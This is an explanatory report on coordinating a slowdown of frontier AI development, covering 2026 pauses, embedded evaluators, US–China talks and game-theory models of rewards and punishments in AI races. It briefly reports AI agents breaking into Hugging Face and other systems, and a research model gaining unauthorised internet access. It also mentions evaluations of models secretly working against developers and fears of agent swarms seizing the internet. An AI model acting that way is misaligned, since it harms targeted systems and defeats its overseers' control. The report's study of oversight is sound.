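OpenAI made an early conditional pledge in its 2018 charter, promising to assist a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years, with the details left to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to AGI, so competitors can hardly plan around the promise. In September 2026, OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic for talent and market share, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

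The Anthropic Institute, a research group within Anthropic, stated in June 2026 that it expected the company to pause if others verifiably did so. This is closer to the conditional commitment described in theory, although an expectation is less binding than a promise. Developers also had no settled way to verify a pause.

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July wanted to fill that gap with an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. It had 1,324 signatures by the start of August (Willison, 2026). Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, and Axios adds that OpenAI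 helped word the statement.

The signatures make it easier for companies to trust one another, because each can see that many of its competitors' senior staff want a way to slow down. The effect is small because signing requires far less sacrifice than delaying a model, and most of the people who signed do not decide when their company trains one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei explains why he now wants to slow down, although he saw little sense in it in 2023. Models then were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive anyone in important ways, so researchers could have learned little from studying them for longer. Current models show much more clearly how alignment goes wrong. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spend the time on alignment.

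Two developments persuaded Amodei. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, whose targets included Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worries that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

He proposes that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with ongoing, employee-like access to its systems and staff. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. He also wants developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and democratic governments to seek some coordination with authoritarian ones. Those measures depend on others joining, so the slowdown itself remains mostly conditional. Committing to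 verification first is sensible if nobody will slow down without proof that the others have.

Amodei's rivals responded within days. Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators too. Amodei had argued that some forms of coordination would need government support, but Altman replied that companies could start without an antitrust exemption or new legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. In the same article, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors but warned against control by "a handful of entities".

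Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he also shared again his suggestion that developers review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and linked it to his proposal for an industry standards body, which could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

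These replies show that the leaders are willing to agree publicly, which is some progress on trust. But none commits its author to a particular limit on training, so rivals have nothing to verify yet. Support was not universal. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes some technology leaders as bristling at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

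On 30 November, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier. According to the summary in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the government could block models that testers judged unsafe, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

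The proposed speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds of self-improvement a year, compared with six for a 60-day wait and four for a 90-day wait. The rule limits how often a model can help build its successor, but not how large each improvement is. Someone would also have to check that work described as safety research did not advance capabilities.

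Some critics want much more than a conditional slowdown. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects even a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks him whether a pause that included every relevant party would be desirable. The answer would affect how to read the Anthropic Institute's statement. A verified worldwide pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states, but Amodei's other two reasons would still apply, so it is unclear how far Anthropic would go even if every rival stopped.

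### What one company can do alone

Developers have slowed down without any agreement, but only briefly. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, for a little over two weeks. The Indian Express reported in mid-September that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while the company put new safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

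Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's security and alignment. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Freedom Bunker reports that no incident prompted the delay, that Anthropic will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory, and that the company has also held back general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

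Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That gap roughly limits how long a developer can delay on its own. All of these pauses were shorter than a typical lead, so a company could take them without falling far behind. The extra year or two that Amodei considers useful is several times longer, and a developer that took it alone would no longer be at the frontier.

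OpenAI's pauses are also weak evidence of whether it would honour a coordinated scheme. It paused to deal with its own problems, whereas Alaga and Schuett's scheme would require a company to pause because a competitor's model had failed. Amodei urges every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and notes that Anthropic and others have had similar but less severe incidents. His proposal is close to Alaga and Schuett's notification step, but without an agreement, each company decides for itself what acting that way involves.

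### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders have trouble judging how fast a developer is progressing, because it may keep its strongest models in-house for some time. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) favours slowing the release of new models but not their development. Such a rule would be easy to check, since releases are public, but it would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build a better one. Enforcing limits on this kind of recursive self-improvement requires information from inside the company.

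Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions close to those of a company's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they could observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk directly to employees. To check the 14-day rule, for example, an evaluator could compare the date training ended with records of when researchers began to use the model.

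Some of this already works. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution probably accounted for most of the increase. Including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Researchers who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace of progress had barely changed apart from a single jump.

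The investigation also shows how hard a speed limit would be to enforce. METR's range for the acceleration is about 1.3 to 3 times, so a company accused of breaking a limit of, say, 1.5 times could plausibly deny it. Rules about dates or computing power would be easier to check. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration, along with some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk, which a rival would want to read when deciding whether to keep pausing.

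By December 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to let evaluators in. The terms below come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with employee-like access; can publish without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
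| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
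| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic is the closest to what a pacing agreement would need. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the hidden text. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Excluding architecture could matter for pacing, because a better architecture may let a company advance quickly without using more computing power.

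OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluators have no access to the company's internal messaging system, that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and that none of the four projects checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. He and three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed regard this as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access. OpenAI presents the projects as a first phase that fulfils its commitments under the White House accord. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI has declined to confirm something, which a company hiding a training run would have an obvious reason to do.

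Part of the disagreement is about trade secrets. NDTV, citing Reuters, reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that the information the companies most want to protect is often relevant to the risks. Such secrecy weakens a conditional agreement even when everyone is honest, because companies learn about breaches from what evaluators publish. Each month spent arguing over redactions can let cheating stay hidden longer.

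Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they inspect. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that they should not own shares in the company. More than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, went further in a public letter in September. They demanded that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier developers and accept no payment that depends on their findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

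Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture directly for its evaluation work but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still questions its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Pooled funding would help with both problems by making evaluators less dependent on any one company's goodwill, and it would also suit the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett describe. METR partly fills that role because it now works inside two rival developers, but neither developer has promised to pause if METR finds a danger at the other.

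### Governments and the US–China talks

A legal duty to pause would not depend on the companies' goodwill, but President Donald Trump opposes one in the United States. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". According to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November 2026 elections, but overriding a veto takes 290 and 67. Even if every Democrat backed a strong bill, it would therefore need the support of up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Both would help expose a developer that broke an agreement.

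American companies would still worry about China, and China is suspicious of their motives. Romero quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei's own terms give the charge some basis. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants any slowdown to keep China from overtaking the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

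An agreement that keeps one side behind is harder to sustain. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 1.5 a month to China, instead of 3, because the chip restrictions stay in place. The lowest δ at which China would keep to the agreement then rises from 0.5 to 0.875, and at δ = 0.9 the agreement can survive only one month of hidden cheating instead of six. Wiblin believes export controls would give the United States more leverage in negotiating a treaty. That is plausible, since controls also reduce what China can gain by racing. But they would work best if the United States were willing to relax them in return for verified restraint.

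After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. If agents from an American laboratory broke into Chinese systems, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US government could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. This addresses the problem of false alarms that Green and Porter described. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither government has announced a way to inspect the other's training runs, and neither could use the channel to detect a run that the other chose to hide.

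## Rewards and punishments in formal models of the race

A developer that responds to a rival's corner-cutting by racing adds to the danger for everyone. It could instead slow that rival down or help careful rivals move faster. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added both options to the model of the race between SAFE and UNSAFE developers described earlier. They found that punishment reduces unsafe development under a wider range of conditions than reward does, but can also stop developers from taking risks that would have benefited them all.

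### Changing a rival's speed

A SAFE developer moves at speed 1 and an UNSAFE one at a higher speed *s*. The first new strategy, the punisher, always plays SAFE. If its rival played UNSAFE in the previous round, the punisher cuts the rival's speed by *s*<sub>β</sub> and loses *s*<sub>α</sub> of its own. With *s* = 1.5, *s*<sub>β</sub> = 1 and *s*<sub>α</sub> = 0.3, for example, the rival slows to 0.5 and the punisher to 0.7. This is a peer sanction, a penalty that one developer imposes on another, usually at some loss to itself. In practice, a punisher might report misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refuse to collaborate.

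The other new strategy is a rewarder, which also always plays SAFE. It raises the speed of a SAFE rival by *s*<sub>β</sub> and lowers its own by *s*<sub>α</sub>, as a company might by sharing knowledge or lending staff.

Both incentives act on developers' speed because speed determines who wins the prize. Han and colleagues kept the original model's prize of 10,000, race of 100 steps and small sums per round. They also tried a version in which UNSAFE developers lose a round's income whenever they are caught. The results held because a round's income is tiny compared with the prize.

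### How strategies spread

As in the original model, developers tend to copy whoever is doing better. The population consists of 100 developers that race in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with another's and may copy the other's strategy, with probability

1/(1 + e<sup>−β(other's payoff − own payoff)</sup>).

The number β sets how strongly a developer's success affects whether others copy it. With β = 0.01, which Han and colleagues use for most results, a developer copies an equally successful one 50 per cent of the time and one that earns 50 more per round 62 per cent of the time. A difference of 50 equals each SAFE developer's share of the prize per round when two of them race.

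Very occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random. The new strategy then either dies out or spreads to everyone, an outcome biologists call fixation. A strategy that does as well as the existing one has a 1 in 100 chance of fixation. Han and colleagues use these probabilities to calculate how much time the population spends on each strategy in the long run. A result of 30 per cent UNSAFE means that the whole population is reckless 30 per cent of the time.

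### When punishment works

Suppose that punishment is strong enough to halt both sides (*s*<sub>α</sub> and *s*<sub>β</sub> are both at least *s*). If a punisher meets an UNSAFE developer, neither finishes and neither gets the prize. In units of what each of two SAFE developers earns, and ignoring the small sums that change hands each round, the payoffs are

- 1 for each of two punishers,
- 0 for a punisher facing an UNSAFE developer,
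- 0 for an UNSAFE developer facing a punisher, instead of 2*s*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) against an ordinary SAFE one,
- *s*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) for each of two UNSAFE developers.

Punishers do better in an evenly split population if 1 + 0 > 0 + *s*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>), or

*p*<sub>r</sub> > 1 − 1/*s*.

With *s* = 1.5, punishment lowers the risk above which safety beats haste from 0.78 to 0.33. The lower value is the bottom edge of the dilemma region, where safety is better for all developers but normally loses to haste. The punisher earns nothing from the confrontation, but it succeeds because the reckless developer no longer wins easily.

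Weaker punishment has less effect. If *s*<sub>α</sub> and *s*<sub>β</sub> are equal but smaller than *s*, the UNSAFE developer still wins, but needs *r* = (*W* − *s*<sub>α</sub>)/(*s* − *s*<sub>α</sub>) rounds to do so, where *W* is the length of the race. Punishers then have the advantage if

*p*<sub>r</sub> > 1 − 1/(*s* + 2*W*/*r*).

With *s* = 1.5, the threshold is 0.60 if each side loses 1 unit of speed and 0.56 if each loses 1.125. Punishment promotes cooperation here even when both sides lose the same amount of speed, whereas in ordinary social dilemmas it does so only if it hurts the target much more than the punisher.

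Very efficient punishment can suppress profitable risk-taking, a problem Han and colleagues call over-regulation. At speeds of 0.7 and 0.5, the punisher overtakes its rival and wins the prize, which gives it a payoff of 1.4. The condition becomes 1 + 1.4 > 1.5(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>), which holds at any level of risk. Below a risk of 0.33, however, two UNSAFE developers earn more than two SAFE ones. As before, this comparison leaves out harm to the public.

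### Who pays for punishing

A strategy that beats UNSAFE in a direct contest may still fail to keep a population safe. The table shows the share of time that everyone is UNSAFE, calculated from Han and colleagues' formulas with *s* = 1.5 and β = 0.01. Each population contains SAFE and UNSAFE developers and, except in the first row, either punishers or rewarders.

| Incentive | *p*<sub>r</sub> = 0.2 | *p*<sub>r</sub> = 0.6 | *p*<sub>r</sub> = 0.75 |
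|---|---|---|---|
| None | Over 99% | Over 99% | 96% |
| Punishment that halts both sides (*s*<sub>α</sub> = 1.5, *s*<sub>β</sub> = 3) | Over 99% | 99% | 31% |
| Cheap, effective punishment (*s*<sub>α</sub> = 0.3, *s*<sub>β</sub> = 1) | 7% | 2% | Under 1% |
| Reward (*s*<sub>α</sub> = 1.5, *s*<sub>β</sub> = 3) | Over 99% | Over 99% | 20% |

At a risk of 0.6, punishment that halts both sides achieves almost nothing, although punishers beat UNSAFE developers in the calculation above. Punishers and ordinary SAFE developers behave identically when no one is UNSAFE, so the population can drift from punishers to ordinary SAFE developers, whom UNSAFE developers can then displace. Recovery is slow because a lone punisher among UNSAFE rivals wins no races. Punishment that slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little avoids this problem because even a lone punisher wins.

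Economists call this second-order free riding. A second-order free rider is careful itself but leaves others to punish careless developers, which lowers the punishers' own payoffs.

Rewards suffer from free riding even more. Two rewarders earn 1 + *s*<sub>β</sub> − *s*<sub>α</sub> each, so they have the advantage over UNSAFE developers if

*p*<sub>r</sub> > 1 − (1 + *s*<sub>β</sub> − *s*<sub>α</sub>)/(3*s*).

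Rewards therefore help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. With the values in the table, the threshold is 0.44. But a SAFE developer that accepts help and gives none earns 8 against a rewarder, which earns almost nothing. Rewarders move the population from UNSAFE to SAFE but soon disappear, and the population stays SAFE until UNSAFE developers return.

At a risk of 0.75, this brief appearance is enough to make reward better than punishment, as Han and colleagues also found for these values. Rewarders earn 2.5 each when they meet, so they establish themselves among reckless developers more easily than punishers do. Rewards have this advantage only when they reduce the giver's payoff and raise the recipient's by much more. At low risk they do not cause over-regulation, because SAFE developers displace rewarders and UNSAFE developers then displace the SAFE ones. Han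 and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer when the risk is unknown and punishments are stronger when it is clearly high. If developers can choose either, punishers displace rewarders by accepting their rewards without giving any in return.

The payoffs also explain why tit-for-tat, the strategy of starting carefully and then copying the rival's last move, does not solve the dilemma on its own. Against an UNSAFE developer, it falls half a step behind in the first round and then only matches its rival's speed, so it never catches up and loses the whole prize, just as an always-SAFE developer would. Copying works better in the repeated games discussed earlier, where developers keep earning payoffs after one bad month.

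### Agreements that developers can refuse

A common body can remove the free-riding problem by doing the punishing itself. No developer then has to slow down to punish another, but the body may still punish risk-taking that does more good than harm. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a five-strategy model in which two developers can agree before the race to play SAFE. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and nobody punishes a developer that openly declined.

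| Strategy | Accepts the agreement? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | SAFE if the rival also accepts, otherwise UNSAFE; punishes cheats |
| Free rider | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always UNSAFE |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always UNSAFE |
| Independent careful developer | No | Always SAFE |

The payoffs show why the option to refuse helps. An open risk-taker earns *s*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) whether it meets a punisher or another risk-taker, because the punisher also rushes when it has no agreement. A punisher earns the same against a risk-taker, but 1 against another punisher. If joining lowers payoffs only slightly, punishers do better whenever 1 > *s*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>), or *p*<sub>r</sub> > 1 − 1/*s*. Developers switch from rushing to taking care at the level of risk at which care becomes better for them all, and no regulator has to estimate that level.

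In the full calculations by Han and colleagues, open risk-takers dominate at low risk, punishers at moderate risk and independent careful developers at high risk. Some cheats survive if punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat (*s*<sub>α</sub> = *s*<sub>β</sub> = 1). The results are similar when an institution punishes the cheats instead, provided the penalty is large enough. A penalty of 1 leaves a cheat at half the speed of a SAFE rival, while a penalty of 0.5 only slows it to the rival's speed and reduces unsafe play less in the dilemma region.

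The mechanism is harder to apply to frontier AI because careful developers have to rush whenever a rival declines to join. In the model, a company can be careful in its race with one rival and reckless in its race with another. A real company that trains one main model for the whole market would have to choose one approach, so a single refusal could end the agreement for everyone, and the public would bear part of the danger. Han and colleagues leave agreements among larger groups to future work.

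### A limited budget for incentives

Institutions also have limited money, with which they must persuade developers both to join and to comply. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) studies this trade-off in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma rather than in the race. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Two players that make an agreement share its cost, ε. The institution can spend a budget of *u* per player on rewarding those who keep the agreement or punishing those who break it.

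With a budget of 2, two players who keep an agreement each earn 1 − ε/2 under punishment, because no one is punished or rewarded, and 3 − ε/2 under reward. A player who never joins earns 0 against other defectors under either incentive. Joining and complying is therefore attractive up to a cost of ε = 2 with punishment and ε = 6 with reward. Reward gives players who would otherwise stay out a reason to join, while punishment does not apply to them.

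In Han's calculations, reward produced more cooperation than punishment except when both the budget and the joining cost were low. Neither worked unless the budget at least covered the cost of cooperating, which is 1 in this game. Using part of the budget to pay players just for joining usually helped, especially alongside punishment, but spending too much on this attracted players who joined and then defected.

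The comparison favours reward because it assumes that a unit of money changes a player's payoff by the same amount whether it is spent on reward or punishment. If nearly everyone complies, an institution has to keep paying rewards, while a credible threat of punishment costs little beyond the inspections. Han acknowledges that rewards may become more expensive as compliance spreads.

Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, tested a similar budget in a game where two firms do best by adopting different technologies, and the firm with the more profitable one promises to compensate the other. Reward again produced more coordination than punishment at every budget they tried. But when the budget was 1 per firm and one technology was much more profitable than the other, moving money from rewarding compliance to rewarding participation steadily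 reduced coordination. So whether to pay firms for joining depends on what keeps them from cooperating.

Regulators also need incentives to do their job well. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models governments that require AI companies to hire private regulators, which can invest in good detection methods or save the money and detect nothing. Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch does not sustain this investment. Good regulators deter companies from being unsafe, so they have nobody to catch, earn no bounties and stop investing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe conduct that they should have found, which requires the government to be able to discover those misses itself.

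With the payoffs used by Bova and colleagues, *s* = 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.6, catching only about a quarter of unsafe companies is enough to make safety spread, if a caught company has to stop altogether. A drawback of very generous payments to regulators is that they also slow companies down when the risk is low.

### Experiments with language models

Researchers have begun to test such formal models by having language models play the roles. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had GPT-4o and Mistral Large act as a user, a developer and a regulator. The user decides whether to trust AI, the developer whether to follow the rules and the regulator whether to enforce them. If the user trusts AI, the developer's payoff is 3.5 for complying, 4 for breaking the rules under a lenient regulator and 2.5 for breaking them under a strict one. Enforcement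 reduces the regulator's payoff by 0.5 or 5, but the government rewards it for catching an offender.

This reward is a bounty of the kind Bova and colleagues warn against. If the developer complies, the regulator can only lose by being strict. In games played once, evolutionary theory mostly predicts trusting users, developers that break the rules and lenient regulators. But when GPT-4o played these roles, users mostly withheld trust, developers' behaviour varied, and regulators became stricter as the reward rose. When users could base their trust on the regulator's reputation, GPT-4o players moved towards trust and safe development, while Mistral Large players still showed little trust. The choice of language model can therefore determine whether a policy appears to work.

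Pham and colleagues recorded 60 sequences of play from each of seven language models and compared them with data from the experiment with human players described earlier. They used the same race, without rewards or punishments. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after every round, and the winner received 100.

| Player | UNSAFE choices in the first five rounds |
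|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

An evolutionary calculation for the same game predicts 99 per cent UNSAFE play when the risk is 10 per cent, 98 per cent when it is 60 per cent and 2 per cent when it is 90 per cent. People's choices changed less sharply with risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* fits them best with frequent random experimentation and a very low β, which means that success only weakly influenced which strategies spread.

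Players who rush about equally often can also behave differently in other ways. GPT-5.4-nano rushed about as often as people did. But a rival's previous move was the best predictor of people's choices, while no single factor predicted the model's choices well. Pham and colleagues identified eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two, each of which began with both players being careful.

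Some models have serious trouble tracking the state of the race. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Describing the same race through a different story changed this model's rate of UNSAFE play by up to 34 percentage points. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about how companies would respond to incentives. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* proposes testing commitments, monitoring and liability next, with human players.

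### Few developers and hidden choices

Frontier AI has a handful of developers that plan ahead, rather than 100 that copy whoever did well last time. Developers also need many races to learn by imitation, and a race for a decisive lead may happen only once. The thresholds are still fairly easy to defend, because comparing payoffs in an evenly split population is the same calculation a single developer would make if it thought its rival equally likely to be careful or reckless. The long-run shares of time are harder to defend, because they depend on imitation, drift and rare experiments.

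Modellers have answered part of the objection by varying who competes with whom, as in the networks of Cimpeanu and colleagues described earlier. Han and colleagues add that the race model gives the same qualitative results for larger groups. But the networks still contain at least 100 developers that learn by copying.

Fudenberg and Koh provide a more direct test, because their two firms look ahead and can change speed at any moment. Danger arises when the leading firm's capabilities exceed a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the threshold and then waits for either safety research or its rival. When the risk is high, the firms restrain themselves this way without separate rewards or punishments, because a disaster would end both firms'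 profits. In Han and colleagues' race, by contrast, a disaster harms only the reckless developer.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain in this model, so funding it would be a kind of reward that does not depend on judging anyone's conduct. Such funding is not sufficient by itself, because when the risk is low enough, racing remains an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

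Hidden behaviour is a more serious difficulty. Punishers in the race see every UNSAFE move one round later, whereas a real company can conceal skipped tests for much longer. The test in which UNSAFE developers sometimes lose a round's income does not address this, because punishers still see every UNSAFE move just as quickly. The effect of delay depends on how strong the punishment is. If punishment slows the punisher to 0.7 steps per round and its rival to 0.5, the punisher can still win a 100-step race only if it notices the cheating within 36 rounds, by which time its rival has covered 54 steps. Hidden capabilities similarly hamper pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

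Developers could also abuse peer sanctions. Han and colleagues note that companies may slow their rivals for selfish reasons, for instance through cyberattacks, but in their model only SAFE developers can punish and only UNSAFE ones can be punished. Without that restriction, a developer could profit from efficient punishment by falsely accusing an equally careful rival. A punisher that wins at speed 0.7 earns 1.4, compared with 1 if it races that rival without punishing it.

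## Rewards and penalties available in practice

Companies and governments have to reward or penalize developers through technology, money, access to models, publicity and the courts. They can't subtract a set amount from a rival's speed, as the punishers in these models do. These instruments encourage care only if they depend on how a developer behaves and matter more to it than the gain from defecting. Most of those available in 2026 don't meet both conditions.

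### Sharing technology with a rival that holds back

A leader could share knowledge it already has with a laggard in exchange for the laggard staying out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022) model this bargain between two states in *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

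Each state builds up AI discoveries, and the leader starts some number ahead. In every period, a state that does research pays 1 and makes a discovery with probability ν. Any discovery may bring transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then gains a fixed amount every period, and the loser bears a fixed cost. An ordinary discovery is worth α/2 per period to each state if both have it, and α per period to the leader if only the leader has it. Research also causes accidents that harm both states. Let *f* be the expected harm to each state from one state's research in one period.

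Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one of its older discoveries, so the gap stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does research, both race from then on. The laggard gets useful technology without having to develop it, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

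Whether both sides keep the bargain depends on the gap between them. A laggard too far behind to win would still do research for the sake of ordinary discoveries if

ν × (α/2) × δ/(1 − δ) > 1 + *f*,

where δ is again the value of next period's payoff relative to this one's. The left-hand side is the expected value of a discovery that pays α/2 in every later period, and the right-hand side is what the research costs the laggard. If the laggard would keep going, the leader has to decide whether to buy it off. Withholding one discovery gains the leader α/2 per period, but the race that follows costs it *f* per period in extra accidents. It therefore shares with a hopeless laggard only if α/2 is no greater than *f*.

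In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, δ = 0.95, ν = 0.4, α = 0.9 and *f* = 0.25. A laggard with no hope of winning spends 1.25 on research worth 3.42, so it never drops out. The leader would gain 0.45 by withholding its discoveries from that laggard and lose only 0.25, so it does not share them. The bargain can work only if the laggard is close enough for the leader to fear losing. Stafford and Trager calculate that both sides accept when the laggard is two discoveries behind. When it is one behind, it prefers to try to win, and when it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries. They call this the Goldilocks effect.

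In this example, the loser of the race loses 4 per period. If the loss were only 1, the leader would have less to fear and would not share, whatever the size of the gap. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of bargain easier to reach.

Money is often a less effective reward for cooperation than shared knowledge. If the leader pays the laggard in cash and continues its research alone, the gap widens until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and races while it still can. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. When discoveries are rare, however, cash can work because the payments last a long time.

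Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can survive hidden cheating. A laggard that researches in secret risks an accident that exposes it, so it may prefer to comply if accidents are costly or transformative AI is far off. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals. But an honest, unlucky leader may run out of discoveries to share, in which case the bargain collapses.

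The nuclear precedent gives the idea some support. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty as only a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Other states objected, and the final text of 1968 promised civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire them. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. Alliances explain part of this restraint. Some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, though one of those studies finds that signing the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Technical help is probably safer with conditions, which most major suppliers began to insist on after India's nuclear test in 1974.

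Sharing technology could speed up an AI race for the same reason that nuclear help could spread weapons. In the model, sharing does not speed up the race, because the laggard receives only older, tested discoveries, and no faster than it would have made its own. This assumes that the leader can share useful technology without giving away the dangerous part. Reactor designs differ from bomb designs, although the knowledge overlaps, but a method that makes a language model better at office work will often make it better at AI research too. Safety methods would be less dangerous to share, but a laggard would give up less in return.

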